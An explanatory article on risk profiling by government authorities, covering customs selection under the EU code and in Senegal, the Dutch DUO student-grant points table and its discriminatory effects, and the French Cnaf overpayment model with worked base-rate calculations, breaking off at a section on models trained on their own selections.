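# Risk profiling in government control: fixed rules, statistical prediction, random selection and the human override

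## What government risk profiling does, and when it does it

In risk profiling, a government authority uses recorded characteristics of people, companies and goods to choose which cases to check. Tax offices apply it to returns and refund claims, customs services to shipments, and benefit agencies to applications for support. A risk profile is a set of characteristics that an authority treats as a sign that a case needs checking. A customs profile, for example, might combine a first-time importer, a heavily taxed product and a country of origin with a bad record. Aslett, González and colleagues (2024), in the International Monetary Fund manual *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration*, date the first "expert systems" for targeting enforcement to the 1970s and 1980s, and heavy investment in machine learning for risk analysis to the 2010s.

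Suppose a company in Antwerp orders a container of ceramic tiles from outside the European Union. Parliament gave final approval to a new Union Customs Code, the EU law on such imports, on 16 September 2026 (Eunews, 2026). Most of its provisions start to apply twelve months after it enters into force, and until then the 2013 code stays in place. The new text, in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), names nearly every step, which makes it a convenient guide to the process.

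The carrier reports the cargo before loading or arrival, and the company supplies its own data on the tiles, if possible before the ship docks. Software then carries out risk analysis, processing the data, with AI where relevant, to identify or quantify possible risks. If something stands out, the software issues a risk signal. The definition allows either an automatic process or a human assessment to determine whether the risk is present. A control recommendation follows, then a control decision, the individual act by which the customs authorities decide whether to carry out a check. An official is certain to be involved only when somebody opens the container or takes a sample. Customs then release the tiles, suspend the release or refuse it.

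The law also treats the tiles as released if nobody selects them within a set period, so the authorities do not have to react to every consignment. Goods can therefore enter the EU without any official having looked at them or their data. Companies with the new "Trust and Check" status give customs standing access to their electronic systems and may release their own goods on the authorities' behalf.

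Timor-Leste's much smaller customs service works in a similar way. Its *Application of Risk Management to Clearance of Goods* (2019) provides for automated selection at two points. Filters screen the manifest (the carrier's list of cargo), and coded risk profiles and random parameters later screen the importer's declaration.

### Before, during and after

Authorities can check a transaction at three stages, and international trade law has a provision for each. *Article 7* of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement requires members to accept import documents before the goods arrive, so that processing can begin early. It also requires them, as far as possible, to concentrate customs control on high-risk consignments and to speed up the release of low-risk ones. Finally, it requires audits after clearance, when the importer already has the goods.

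In control before a transaction, the authority checks the parties or the papers before there is a transaction to delay. In control during a transaction, or concurrent control, it checks a declaration, claim or shipment while still processing it and before it takes effect. In control after a transaction, it examines what has already happened, usually from the company's books.

*Inspecting less to inspect better* (Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues, 2012) describes how Senegal screened imports at two stages around 2011. Before loading, a private company, COTECNA, screened larger imports and aimed to limit physical inspections at that stage to 10% of import transactions. On arrival, software sorted declarations into five lanes, from immediate release to physical inspection. Audits after clearance had hardly existed in the region until then, and Geourjon and colleagues hoped that fewer border inspections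 would free officers to do them.

The line between before and during is blurry in practice, since the data on the tiles may reach customs while the ship is still at sea. Whether somebody is waiting for the answer matters more than which label applies. The line will blur further under the new code, because traders will feed data into a central EU Customs Data Hub, optional for most of them from March 2031 and compulsory from March 2034. According to Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026), the hub will give authorities real-time access and will ultimately replace the customs declaration.

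In concurrent control, somebody is usually waiting. An auditor who arrives two years later can spend a month on the accounts without delaying the goods, which were released long ago. At the port, each day of delay adds storage charges and may lose the company a customer, and a trader waiting for a tax refund is short of cash in the meantime. To limit such delays, the trade rules require members to allow release before the final calculation of duty, if necessary against a guarantee, and to give perishable goods priority when scheduling examinations. The new EU code also allows customs to release goods on condition that the trader keeps it informed of where they are.

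Under these arrangements, customs also selects goods for checks early, quickly and on partial information. It may have to release goods before anyone knows what is owed on them. The new code provides for cases in which a trusted trader cannot state the final customs value at release and supplies it later, and a carrier may add its information without seeing all of the importer's.

Traders also get less explanation for a delay at the border than for the result of an audit. Once an audit involving the trader is complete, Article 7 requires the authority to give the trader the results and the reasons for them without delay. For goods held at the border, it provides for reasons only if the goods are perishable, the delay is significant and the importer asks in writing, and then only "to the extent practicable".

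The advantage of concurrent control is that it can prevent harm that a later audit can only record. An officer can keep an unsafe toy out of the shops, and a tax office that withholds a false refund does not have to recover the money later.

### Scoring, selecting, acting

People often say that a computer stopped a shipment. That sentence runs together three different acts.

Scoring gives a case a number that estimates, based on past cases, how likely it is to contain an error or a violation. The score alone changes nothing for the company. Selecting means choosing the case for a check, which already causes a delay because the container has to wait until an officer gets to it. Acting means taking a measure such as refusing release or demanding more duty.

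An authority can do any one of these without the other two. A random draw selects without scoring. Planners can score every importer in the country to decide where to post staff, without selecting any of them. Software can act before any official has checked the case, as Ukraine's tax system does when it blocks an invoice.

The new EU code distinguishes the acts in its text. A control decision settles only whether a check takes place, whereas a "customs decision" rules on a particular case and has legal effects for the person concerned. The acts may also happen in different countries. A new EU Customs Authority in Lille will develop and coordinate risk analysis at EU level, Mondaq reports, while national authorities remain responsible for enforcement. A Belgian officer could therefore inspect the tiles because of a risk signal from an EU-level system.

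A flag is the system's mark that an official should check a case; it does not establish a violation. An override is an official's power to set aside the system's result by lifting a flag, adding a case that the software did not flag or stopping a measure. Under the "comply or explain" principle in the new code, national customs authorities must follow control recommendations from the EU level or give compelling reasons for not doing so. Because they have to give reasons only when they override a recommendation, the principle encourages them to follow it.

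### Rules, scores and draws

The simplest way to select is a fixed condition, or deterministic rule, that always gives the same result for the same data. Senegal's older system sent a declaration to physical inspection if the importer was on a blacklist or the goods were worth more than an amount each customs office set for itself. People who know the trade write these rules, an approach Aslett and colleagues call "top-down". Anyone can check afterwards whether a rule applied. But smugglers can also work out the rules, and Geourjon and colleagues complain that customs services in developing countries seldom update theirs.

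Analysts build a risk score the opposite way, "bottom-up" from data. They take past declarations, note which ones turned out to be fraudulent and look for patterns. In SAGAR, the system that Senegal was building, the software combined the past fraud rates of the importer, product, country of origin and customs regime into one score for each new declaration. A score can rank thousands of cases that no rule singles out. It can also be wrong where the records are incomplete, because fraudulent declarations that nobody caught are counted as honest.

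Random selection gives every case in the draw a known chance of being selected, regardless of what anyone believes about it. This includes shipments from companies with spotless records. Article 7 expressly allows random selection, and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes it as an option for customs services that wish to be more cautious. That description understates its value. Geourjon and colleagues want a significant proportion of inspections to be selected at random, because importers and corrupt officials who learn the criteria will otherwise adapt to them.

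### Hits and false positives

How well a selection method works depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain an error or violation. The hit rate is the share of checked cases in which officials find one. The third quantity is the number of false positives, which are correct cases that the system flags.

In the first quarter of 2011, Senegal's customs service inspected all 7,947 declarations from registered importers, if only on paper, and 56 of them (0.7%) led to litigation. The figures are old, but because the inspections covered every declaration, they are about as close to a base rate of fraud as customs records get. Officers surely missed some fraud, so the true rate is probably higher.

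The existing system had sent about two thirds of the declarations to the stricter lanes, where officers scanned or opened the goods or visited the importer. Of these declarations, 34 led to litigation and 5,192 did not. (The paper's text gives 5,192 as the total, but its percentages are correct only if that is the number without litigation.) The hit rate was 0.65%, slightly below the base rate, so random selection would have done as well. In the next quarter, the hit rate was 0.93%, slightly above the base rate of 0.8%.

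Geourjon and colleagues then applied SAGAR's score to the same quarters. In the first quarter, the score would have sent 2,032 declarations to the strict lanes instead of 5,226 and still caught 28 of the 34 cases, a hit rate of 1.38%. In the second, the hit rate would have risen to 1.72%, but the score would have caught only 24 of 45 cases, so a hit rate can rise while more fraud goes undetected. The researchers call this "only a slightly worse result", which is generous given that the score would have missed nearly half of the known cases.

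SAGAR's better quarter would still have held up 2,004 declarations that led to no litigation, around 70 for each one that did. These false positives result more from the low base rate than from any defect in the software. If fewer than one case in a hundred contains a violation, a method can double the hit rate and still be wrong about nearly every case it flags.

A hit rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the hit rate of random selection. *A Roadmap for Analytics in Taxpayer Supervision* (Pijnenburg, Kowalczyk and van der Hel-van Dijk, 2017) cites an Indian study of value-added tax returns in which statistical selection raised the hit rate up to 3.5 times compared with random audits.

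### Why authorities select at all

The most obvious reason for risk profiling is that there are too many cases to check them all. Pijnenburg and colleagues describe tax administrations with a growing number of taxpayers and, in many countries, shrinking staff and budgets. The European Commission's 2023 reform proposal describes customs services as "squeezed" between more complex tasks and a sharp increase in low-value online orders. Under the *General Provisions* of the EU's 2013 customs code, customs controls other than random checks rest primarily on electronic risk analysis.

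Selection also benefits people who are not selected, because customs can release shipments from the port sooner if it can tell which ones are probably fine. This is the main argument for risk management made by the International Trade Centre, an agency that supports exporters in poorer countries. It warns that limited resources combined with outdated methods cause avoidable delay. The benefit depends on how well customs sorts shipments; Senegal's old system, for example, inspected nearly everyone but found almost nothing.

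The last reason is distrust of the officer at the counter. An official who decides alone which containers to open can take bribes for that decision. Geourjon and colleagues therefore regard dependence on human judgment as a major shortcoming of the older selection systems, and favour statistical methods for removing the need for it. This seems right as far as it goes, but people still have discretion in choosing the criteria. In Senegal, a committee of customs officials and COTECNA staff chose them, and individual customs offices added their own. The committee made a choice about all importers that an officer used to make in front of one, which made the choice harder to influence with bribes but also much harder for importers to see.

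The power to override a flag lets officers protect an honest importer from a bad rule, but a corrupt officer would want to keep that power too. An authority that automates selection because it does not trust its officers therefore needs further precautions before it can rely on them to correct the system's mistakes.

Which acts can an authority leave to a machine, and which need an official who is able and willing to overrule it? The answer may differ between a score that nobody acts on, a check that delays a container by a day, and a measure that stops a business from trading.

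## Selection by fixed rules

A rule engine is software that applies a list of deterministic rules to every case. It tests data about the case against the rules' conditions, produces a yes, a no or a number of points, and triggers an action, such as sending a container to physical inspection. It does not learn from the cases, so a bad rule stays in use until somebody rewrites it.

Customs services and tax offices, including Germany's, use such rules, but the best-documented example concerns student grants in the Netherlands. Students there can receive a grant for living away from their parents, and some registered at another address while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays the grants, used a fixed points table to help decide whose address to check. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues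 (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

### From a student's record to a home visit

DUO later commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The resulting report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias"), describes the process in detail. DUO started with a list of everyone who received the grant on a given date. For each student, the software looked up the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's postcode and the parents'. In pseudocode, it then did the following:

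```
R1 = education_factor[education]       # 1.2 vocational, levels 1-2

# 1.1 vocational, levels 3-4

# 1.0 higher professional

# 0.8 university
R2 = points[distance_band, age_band]   # up to 120; 0 if distance unknown
R3 = correction[age_now, age_left_home, age_at_current_address]

# 0 to 30
score = round(R1 * (R2 + R3))

if   score >= 80: category = 1         # very high risk
elif score >= 60: category = 2         # high
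elif score >= 40: category = 3         # medium
elif score >= 20: category = 4         # low
elif score >= 1:  category = 5         # very low
else:             category = 6         # unknown
```

A 19-year-old who lives three kilometres from her parents gets 75 points from the table. If she is on a vocational course at level 1 or 2, her score rises to 90, which is very high risk. At university she would score 60, or 32, which is low risk, if she lived twelve kilometres away instead of three. The correction R3 matters only for older students. It restores some points to those who left home young and have stayed at the same address for years, because the table otherwise lowers their score as they age.

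DUO called the result a risk score, but it only ranks students relative to one another. A score of 90 points does not correspond to any known probability of misuse.

Software scored the students. DUO split the list by region, and an official went through it roughly from the highest score to the lowest, removing students who met certain exclusion grounds and picking others for a home visit. A private company made the visit and reported back. If DUO then decided that the student had misused the grant, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

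### The main kinds of rule

A threshold compares a number with a limit. DUO, for example, told its officials to pick out students who travelled more than an hour and a half each way to their course, or who lived at an address with less than 12 square metres per resident.

A watchlist selects anyone who matches an entry on it, as with Senegal's blacklist of importers. DUO had the reverse, a list of people not to select, which included couples who had registered together, single parents, people living with the Salvation Army and, after 2013, residents of student houses.

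Other rules flag mismatches between databases. If the population register linked a student to parents but the student-finance system did not, the official had to examine the case more closely. Such a rule is attractive because it points to something concrete in the case, but a mismatch shows only that two records differ, and may have an innocent explanation. Australia's Robodebt scheme turned mismatches in income data into welfare debts without allowing for this possibility.

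A rule can also combine characteristics that mean little separately. Being young or living with relatives is common among students, but DUO's instructions made the combination a reason for a visit. Investigators had also found families whose children registered at each other's addresses, sometimes in a rotation among several families.

A points table extends this to everybody on the list. Experts decide which characteristics count and how much, and no single characteristic determines the outcome. DUO's table grew out of a pilot in the Twente region in 2009 and 2010. Officials and local fraud investigators chose the criteria from experience, common sense and patterns they saw in lists of students. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but did not document how they had been chosen. Algorithm Audit warns that if investigators picked these students because they already looked suspicious,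 the weights would reproduce those suspicions for the next decade.

### What fixed rules do well

Two students with the same data get the same score, whichever official is on duty. Anyone with the tables can also work out how a score was reached: the 90 points above are 75 for age and distance, multiplied by 1.2 for the course. This transparency allowed Algorithm Audit to reconstruct in 2024 exactly how DUO had scored students ten years earlier. Algorithm Audit could not establish precisely how officials had made their choices, because DUO had no single protocol for their part of the work.

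Selection that starts from rules can also find a lot of misuse. DUO established misuse in 38.9% of the cases it selected in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with 3.6% and 3.8% in random samples from 2014 and 2017. Its process thus did about ten times better than a random draw, whereas Senegal's old rules did no better than one. Even so, DUO found no misuse by about six in ten of the students it selected.

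Those hit rates reflect the whole process, including the officials' choices, so they do not show how much the points table contributed. The random samples are better evidence of that, but they are small. The first covered 387 students and the second 293, which at those rates means about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. Algorithm Audit found a consistent link between misuse and some of the distance bands, but none between misuse and age. Type of education made a significant difference in the first sample but not in the second, and the auditors thought this too unreliable a basis for profiling.

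That does not prove that education and age were useless. With so few cases, the samples could easily miss a moderate difference, and the second contained only vocational students, so it could not show whether they differed from university students. DUO relied on two of its three criteria for more than ten years without good evidence that they worked. A larger random sample could have provided that evidence.

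### Where rules break

Every threshold leads to different treatment for people on either side of it, however close together they are. A 21-year-old in higher professional education who lived exactly five kilometres from his parents scored 65, which was high risk. If he lived one metre further away, he scored 55, which was medium risk, although the extra metre does not change the likelihood of misuse. An importer who has worked out a customs limit can also keep a shipment just below it.

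Fixed rules become outdated when circumstances change and nobody updates them. In 2015, the Netherlands abolished the basic grant in higher education, and from then on nearly all new recipients were vocational students. DUO considered adjusting the table but left it unchanged. The education factor, meant to distinguish vocational students from others, now mostly added 10% or 20% to everybody's score. A student with 55 points for age and distance would move into the high-risk category just for taking a level 3 or 4 course, as a large share of the people still on the list did.

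Wrong or missing data can distort the result in either direction. When DUO did not know the distance to a student's parents, the table gave zero points. In 2014, 34,050 students, about one in seven, were in the "unknown" category, and DUO gave them low priority. Some had parents who had died or whom the records did not identify, while for others the address had not arrived yet. A different rule could have treated a missing address as suspicious and given all of them top priority, and the software would have applied it just as consistently. Data errors also affected the audit. DUO's data team supplied files for 2014 and 2019 that also contained data from 2013 and 2018, and Algorithm Audit had already published a version of its report before the error was discovered.

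Rules can also count the same characteristic twice. The table already gave extra points to students who lived near their parents, and officials then had instructions to look out for those students. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. Algorithm Audit thinks this double counting probably explains the difference.

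DUO's table has 160 combinations of education, age and known distance, few enough to read in an afternoon. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million. In a system with hundreds of rules, nobody can test every combination, and the outcome for a case may depend on whether an exemption comes before or after the rule that selects it. Each flag can still be traced to a condition, but nobody can say in advance whom the rules together will select.

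### Stand-ins for origin and class

A proxy is a characteristic that looks neutral but correlates with a sensitive one. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, gives the example of a fraud model that uses postcodes. The model has no data on migration background, but people of different backgrounds live in different places, so a person's postcode partly indicates their background.

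DUO's table did not include origin either. The first sign of a problem came from a survey of lawyers, which Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* describes. The lawyers said that 367 of the 376 students they had defended in such cases had a migrant background. This was weak evidence of bias, because 38 of the 70 lawyers the journalists approached supplied no information, and students who go to court are not typical of all students. But questions in parliament followed, and DUO stopped using the profile in 2023.

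DUO did not record its students' origin, so it could not test the suspicion with its own data. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals for more than 300,000 students, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow the students through the process. The table gives the figures for 2014.

| What happened to the student | Students with a non-European migration background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
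|---|---|
| Points table gave a high-risk score | 2.0 times as often |
| Official selected the student for a check, among those with a high-risk score | 5.5 times as likely |
| Official selected the student for a check, among those with a low-risk score | 1.8 times as likely |
| Official selected the student for a home visit, all scores together | 6.2 times as often |
| Home visit that revealed no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |

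The points table accounts for the first figure, mainly because it added points for vocational education and for living close to home. About a fifth of the students with a score counted as high risk, far more than DUO could visit, so officials picked whom to visit, and their choices made the disparity much larger.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that the instructions may have been at fault. The instruction to exempt student houses, for example, protects the students who live in them. But officials could also see names and addresses on their lists. *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reports that the ministry admitted students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to get a visit.

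Holstege and colleagues also tested the points table. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, so their study is more a check on the method than an independent second opinion. Their software used education, age and distance, but no data on origin, to sort 214,599 students into groups with very different rates of high-risk scores. It produced three groups, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students counted as high risk. The researchers then used national statistics to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these groups, respectively, had a non-European migration background. An agency that is not allowed to collect data on ethnicity could use this technique to decide which differences to investigate, although the software cannot establish whether a difference is discriminatory.

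The age criterion favoured students with a non-European background, although the table as a whole put them at a disadvantage. Students over 22 were more likely to have such a background, and the table gave them fewer points than younger students. Someone who inspected only the age criterion would therefore have missed the overall disadvantage.

Algorithm Audit concludes that the data cannot show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random samples are too small. The last two rows of the table give some reason to think they did. These students were 6.2 times as likely to get a visit but only 3.0 times as likely to get an unfounded one, so visits to them must have led to a finding of misuse more often than visits to students of Dutch origin. But the comparison covers only the people whom officials chose to visit, for reasons that may have differed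 between the groups, and nobody has been able to test whether the visits were even-handed. DUO also lost about a quarter of the court cases. Even if students with a migration background did misuse the grant more often, the honest students among them were far more likely to be visited than honest students of Dutch origin.

The education factor raises a separate issue of class, because it openly penalised vocational students. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) ("Reckless risk profiling") lists them alongside racialised groups as the students DUO checked more often. Dutch equal-treatment law covers origin but not type of education. The factor can therefore breach that law by indirectly disadvantaging students of certain origins, but vocational students have no claim under it even though the factor targets them directly.

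### Does the same rule for everyone make it fair, or lawful?

One argument for selection by fixed rules is that a deterministic rule treats like cases alike, unaffected by moods or bribes. The EU's Court of Justice also gave fixed criteria some support when it required that air passengers be screened using criteria set in advance rather than self-learning ones.

But whoever writes the rule decides which cases count as alike. DUO's table treated two students as different because one was training to be a plumber and the other was studying law. DUO applied the table consistently, so that judgment, right or wrong, applied to every student in the country. It therefore did more damage than an official with the same prejudice would have done in one regional office.

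The Netherlands' highest social security court accepts risk profiles if the distinction they make is suitable, necessary and proportionate. This test applies whether or not the software learns. DUO could not show that its profile met the test. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the national data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and therefore considered DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

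The education ministry's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, describes an appeal in which the Overijssel district court excluded the evidence against a student because DUO had obtained it through an indirectly discriminatory selection. A defect in the first automated step could therefore undo a case that people had investigated and decided. The minister apologised in 2024 and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

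The three criteria had been open to inspection since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, journalists, lawyers or the ministry had warned DUO about the risk of bias. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly branded parents as fraudsters, DUO re-examined the profile. It concluded that the profile did not discriminate directly and kept using it. DUO does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination.

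Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling, including rule-based profiling, in social security, migration and law enforcement. It objects mainly that profiling singles people out for resembling a group rather than for anything they have done. This objection fits DUO's points table well, since a student has no say in where her parents live. It is less persuasive against a rule that selects a student registered in a building where nobody is allowed to live. Amnesty also criticises how little published evidence there is that profiling works. DUO's hit rates are some evidence, with the reservations above, but they could not make a profile acceptable if nobody had justified its criteria.

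Other Dutch agencies have been trying to avoid the same mistake. On condition of anonymity, two social security agencies let a researcher read their internal documents, attend some of their meetings and interview 31 people in late 2024. Both use simple queries that select people once. If a query finds a lot of misallocated benefits, it may become a recurring selection. One agency also uses machine-learning models. The other had been developing one but put the work on hold.

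Both agencies examine a planned selection for its effects on privacy and rights, and ask lawyers and data analysts whether the criteria could discriminate. The first also compares the people selected with its data on nationality, birth abroad, gender and age. It cannot do this for ethnicity, which it is not allowed to record. Even when staff can measure a disparity, they do not know how large it must be to be unacceptable, and management may end up deciding. The interviews describe procedures, and the agencies checked the account for accuracy before publication. It is unknown whether these procedures lead to fewer people suffering discrimination.

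The agencies scrutinize trained models more closely than fixed rules. At the second agency, a model has to pass a broad assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, to which clients and outside experts contribute. The agency's recurring rule-based selections don't meet the policy's definition of a "model", and only internal staff assess them. The first agency also wrote its policy for trained algorithms and was still working out how simple profiles should fit in. A points table like DUO's, which used three criteria and no machine learning, could also have fallen outside such a policy.

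## Selection by statistical prediction

DUO never documented how it had chosen the weights in its points table. In statistical prediction, analysts give a computer past cases whose outcomes they know, and it calculates the weights that best fit those outcomes. It can then use those weights to give any new case a risk score.

France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), has published an unusual amount about its model. Cnaf's local offices pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households every month, based largely on what the households declare about themselves. A new version of the model came into use in January 2026. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) ("Detailed presentation"), published by Cnaf, explains how it works and lists its weights.

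### How analysts build a score

Analysts first have to decide what the score should predict. Cnaf chose an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasts at least six months. This target covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, which requires intent. The six-month minimum is meant to exclude overpayments that would have disappeared even without an inspection.

The target does not include underpayments, although the same confusing forms cause both underpayments and overpayments. Members of Cnaf's ethics committee questioned this at their October 2025 meeting. According to the minutes, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (Cnaf, 2025), Cnaf replied that households and local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. This difference is a reason to look harder for overpayments, but the model still finds the remaining 10%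 of underpayments only by accident.

Next, the analysts need cases whose outcome they already know. Cnaf used 12,000 files that its staff had drawn at random and checked in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. About 2,160 of them (18%) contained an overpayment that met the target. This rate is far higher than Senegal's 0.7%, mainly because Cnaf counts mistakes, while Senegal counted litigation.

The computer then fits a model to the checked cases. Cnaf uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

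```
p = 1 / (1 + e^-(b0 + b1*x1 + b2*x2 + ... + bk*xk))
```

Here p is the estimated probability that a file contains the kind of overpayment Cnaf is looking for. The symbols x1 to xk stand for k characteristics of the household. In Cnaf's model each x is 1 if the household has the characteristic and 0 if it does not. The coefficients b1 to bk are the weights. A positive weight raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. The constant b0 sets the probability for a reference household, for which every x is 0. The number e is about 2.718. The sum in the brackets can be any number, and the rest of the formula turns it into a value between 0 and 1.

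To fit the model, the computer searches for the coefficients that make the outcomes in the 12,000 files most probable. Good coefficients produce a high p for most files with an overpayment and a low p for most of the others.

Finally, the authority ranks new cases by their score and decides where to stop. It can check every case above a cut-off, such as 0.8, or start at the top and continue until staff run out of time. Cnaf's approach is closer to the second. Its software rescores every household each month, and inspectors get a list with the highest scores first. They also consider other information and plan home visits to reduce travel. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group on bias, the great majority of files that inspectors check have scores in the top 5%. Inspectors check almost all of the top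 1%, though under the previous model 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more went a year without a check.

### What Cnaf left out

A computer will use any characteristic that improves the model's fit, so the analysts have to decide which ones to include. Cnaf kept a sensitive characteristic only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. It removed gender and address because no benefit depends on gender and no rule explains why an address should matter by itself. It kept the children's age because entitlement to several benefits ends at a certain age.

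Nationality would have passed this test, because foreign nationals have to meet special conditions that can lead to overpayments, but Cnaf removed it as too sensitive. Disability benefits also passed but added too little to the prediction to stay in the final model. Cnaf excluded data on how often people phone or log in, and on earlier checks and disputes.

Cnaf uses two models, one for the months before a reform of income declarations and one for the months after it. Since March 2025 (October 2024 in a few areas), the declarations for two benefits have come pre-filled with data from employers and social security bodies, which should prevent many mistakes. Model 1, for the months before the reform, uses 17 characteristics, and model 2 uses 11. Cnaf weights each model by the share of the past 24 months it covers, so in most of the country a score calculated at the start of October 2026 gives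 model 1 a weight of 5/24 and model 2 19/24. From March 2027, only model 2 will count.

### One household's score

Cnaf publishes the weights as odds ratios, which are easier to work with than the coefficients. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A characteristic's odds ratio is e raised to the power of its coefficient. To score a household, one multiplies the ratios for all its characteristics.

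Take a single mother who earns slightly less than the minimum wage. She receives €700 a month in benefits, including €260 of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages. Compare her with a couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and get less than €200 a month. In model 2, they have these odds ratios:

| Characteristic | Single mother | Working couple |
|---|---|---|
| Work situation of the adults | 1.0 | 0.8 |
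| Total benefits per month | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| *Prime d'activité* per month | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Income relative to the minimum wage | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| All other characteristics | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 4.68 | 0.32 |

Her odds of a large, long overpayment are 4.68 times those of the reference household and nearly 15 times those of the couple. If she also had a 20-year-old living at home, the model would multiply her odds by another 2.1.

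These numbers rank the two households but are not probabilities, because the list of odds ratios does not include the constant b0. Suppose the reference household had a 5% probability of an overpayment. The single mother's probability would be about 20% and the couple's less than 2%. She would rank far above the couple on the inspector's list, although about four in five mothers like her would not have been overpaid.

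An odds ratio describes a characteristic's effect when the others stay the same, so it can differ a lot from the raw figures. Among households that get more than €525 a month in family allowances, 29% had an overpayment that met the target, well above the average. Yet in model 1 the odds ratio for these allowances is 0.8, so they lower the score. Cnaf explains that the allowances themselves cause few mistakes. Large families tend to receive other benefits that cause more, and those benefits have their own odds ratios.

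One of the weights in Model 2 looks unreliable. The model multiplies a household's odds by 2.9 if, in at least two declarations, the household corrected the pre-filled income downwards by more than €150 a month on average and the specialist unit did not verify the corrections. But the training files cover October 2021 to March 2023, before declarations were pre-filled, so Cnaf estimated the effect by comparing what households had declared at the time with the income data that now fill the forms. Forgetting to declare a bonus is different from deliberately changing a figure on the form. Cnaf says that most corrections are wrong, which supports giving them some weight, but the figure of 2.9 was estimated from households that had never made one. A parent who corrects a salary that their employer misreported could move up the list.

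### How well the model works

In the files that Cnaf used to build the model, the characteristics clearly separate high-risk from low-risk households. The target overpayment occurred in 8% of couples in which both partners worked, 42% of households that received more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, and 48% of households for which Cnaf reconstructed repeated downward corrections. The annex gives such shares for every characteristic but no hit rate for the model as a whole.

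Cnaf tested the first of the new models between April and July 2025. It told the ethics committee that the model had found target overpayments in a larger share of tested files than its predecessor, and that the average amount overpaid was higher. The minutes contain no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. A hit rate of 25% would be modest against a base rate of 18%, though it would have been excellent in Senegal. Cnaf plans to compare the model with a random draw and with checking the households that receive the most money. The second comparison may be more informative, because much of the score already depends on how much a household receives.

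The files used to build the model also predate the reform that introduced pre-filled forms. A year after pre-filling began, households were approving 96% of the forms without asking for a change (Cnaf, 2026). If mistakes become rarer, the true base rate will fall below 18%.

How much the model matters depends on which checks one counts. Cnaf's local offices carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 92% of them were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. The previous model selected 166,000, or less than 1% of the total. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press kit, gives that figure prominently, along with the model's 6.5% share of the checks that staff carried out. But Cnaf also says that the model accounted for 46% of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind, which sworn inspectors carry out. (It says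 elsewhere that a third of the model's checks were on site, which would make the share about 60%, so one of the figures must be off.)

Of the checks that the model prompted, 7% ended in a finding of fraud. The model is designed to detect overpayments of any cause, so this figure is not its hit rate. Cnaf expects to move inspectors to these checks as pre-filled forms make others unnecessary, so the model's share of all checks is likely to grow.

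### Why most flags can be wrong

The low base rate that led to so many false positives in Senegal would also lead to many with a much better model. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000,000 declarations, of which 20,000 (2%) are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the correct ones.

The model then flags 16,000 wrong declarations and 5% of the 980,000 correct ones, which is another 49,000. About 25% of the 65,000 flagged declarations are therefore wrong. An official who reads "the model catches 80% of errors" and assumes that a flagged taxpayer is 80% likely to have made one has confused the share of wrong declarations that the model flags (80%) with the share of flagged declarations that are wrong (about 25%).

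With a base rate s, a share c of wrong cases that the model catches and a share f of correct cases that it flags, the general formula is:

```
hit rate = s*c / (s*c + (1 - s)*f)
```

The same model would have a hit rate of about 78% at Cnaf's base rate of 18%, and about 10% at Senegal's 0.7%. An authority therefore learns little from a vendor's accuracy claim until it knows its own base rate. The tax office's model is still useful with a hit rate of 25%, since only 2% of randomly selected declarations would contain an error.

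Raising the cut-off improves the hit rate, but the model misses more errors. Suppose that with a stricter cut-off it flags half of the wrong declarations and 1% of the correct ones. The tax office then has only 19,800 flagged declarations to check, about half of which contain errors, but it misses 10,000 wrong declarations instead of 4,000. Which cut-off is better depends on how much an undetected error costs, how a check affects a person who has done nothing wrong, and how many inspectors there are, so the choice cannot be made on statistical grounds alone.

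### When a model learns from its own choices

Cnaf's training files came from a random draw. Many authorities only have records of the cases that somebody chose to check, and a model trained on those records can make errors that are hard to notice.

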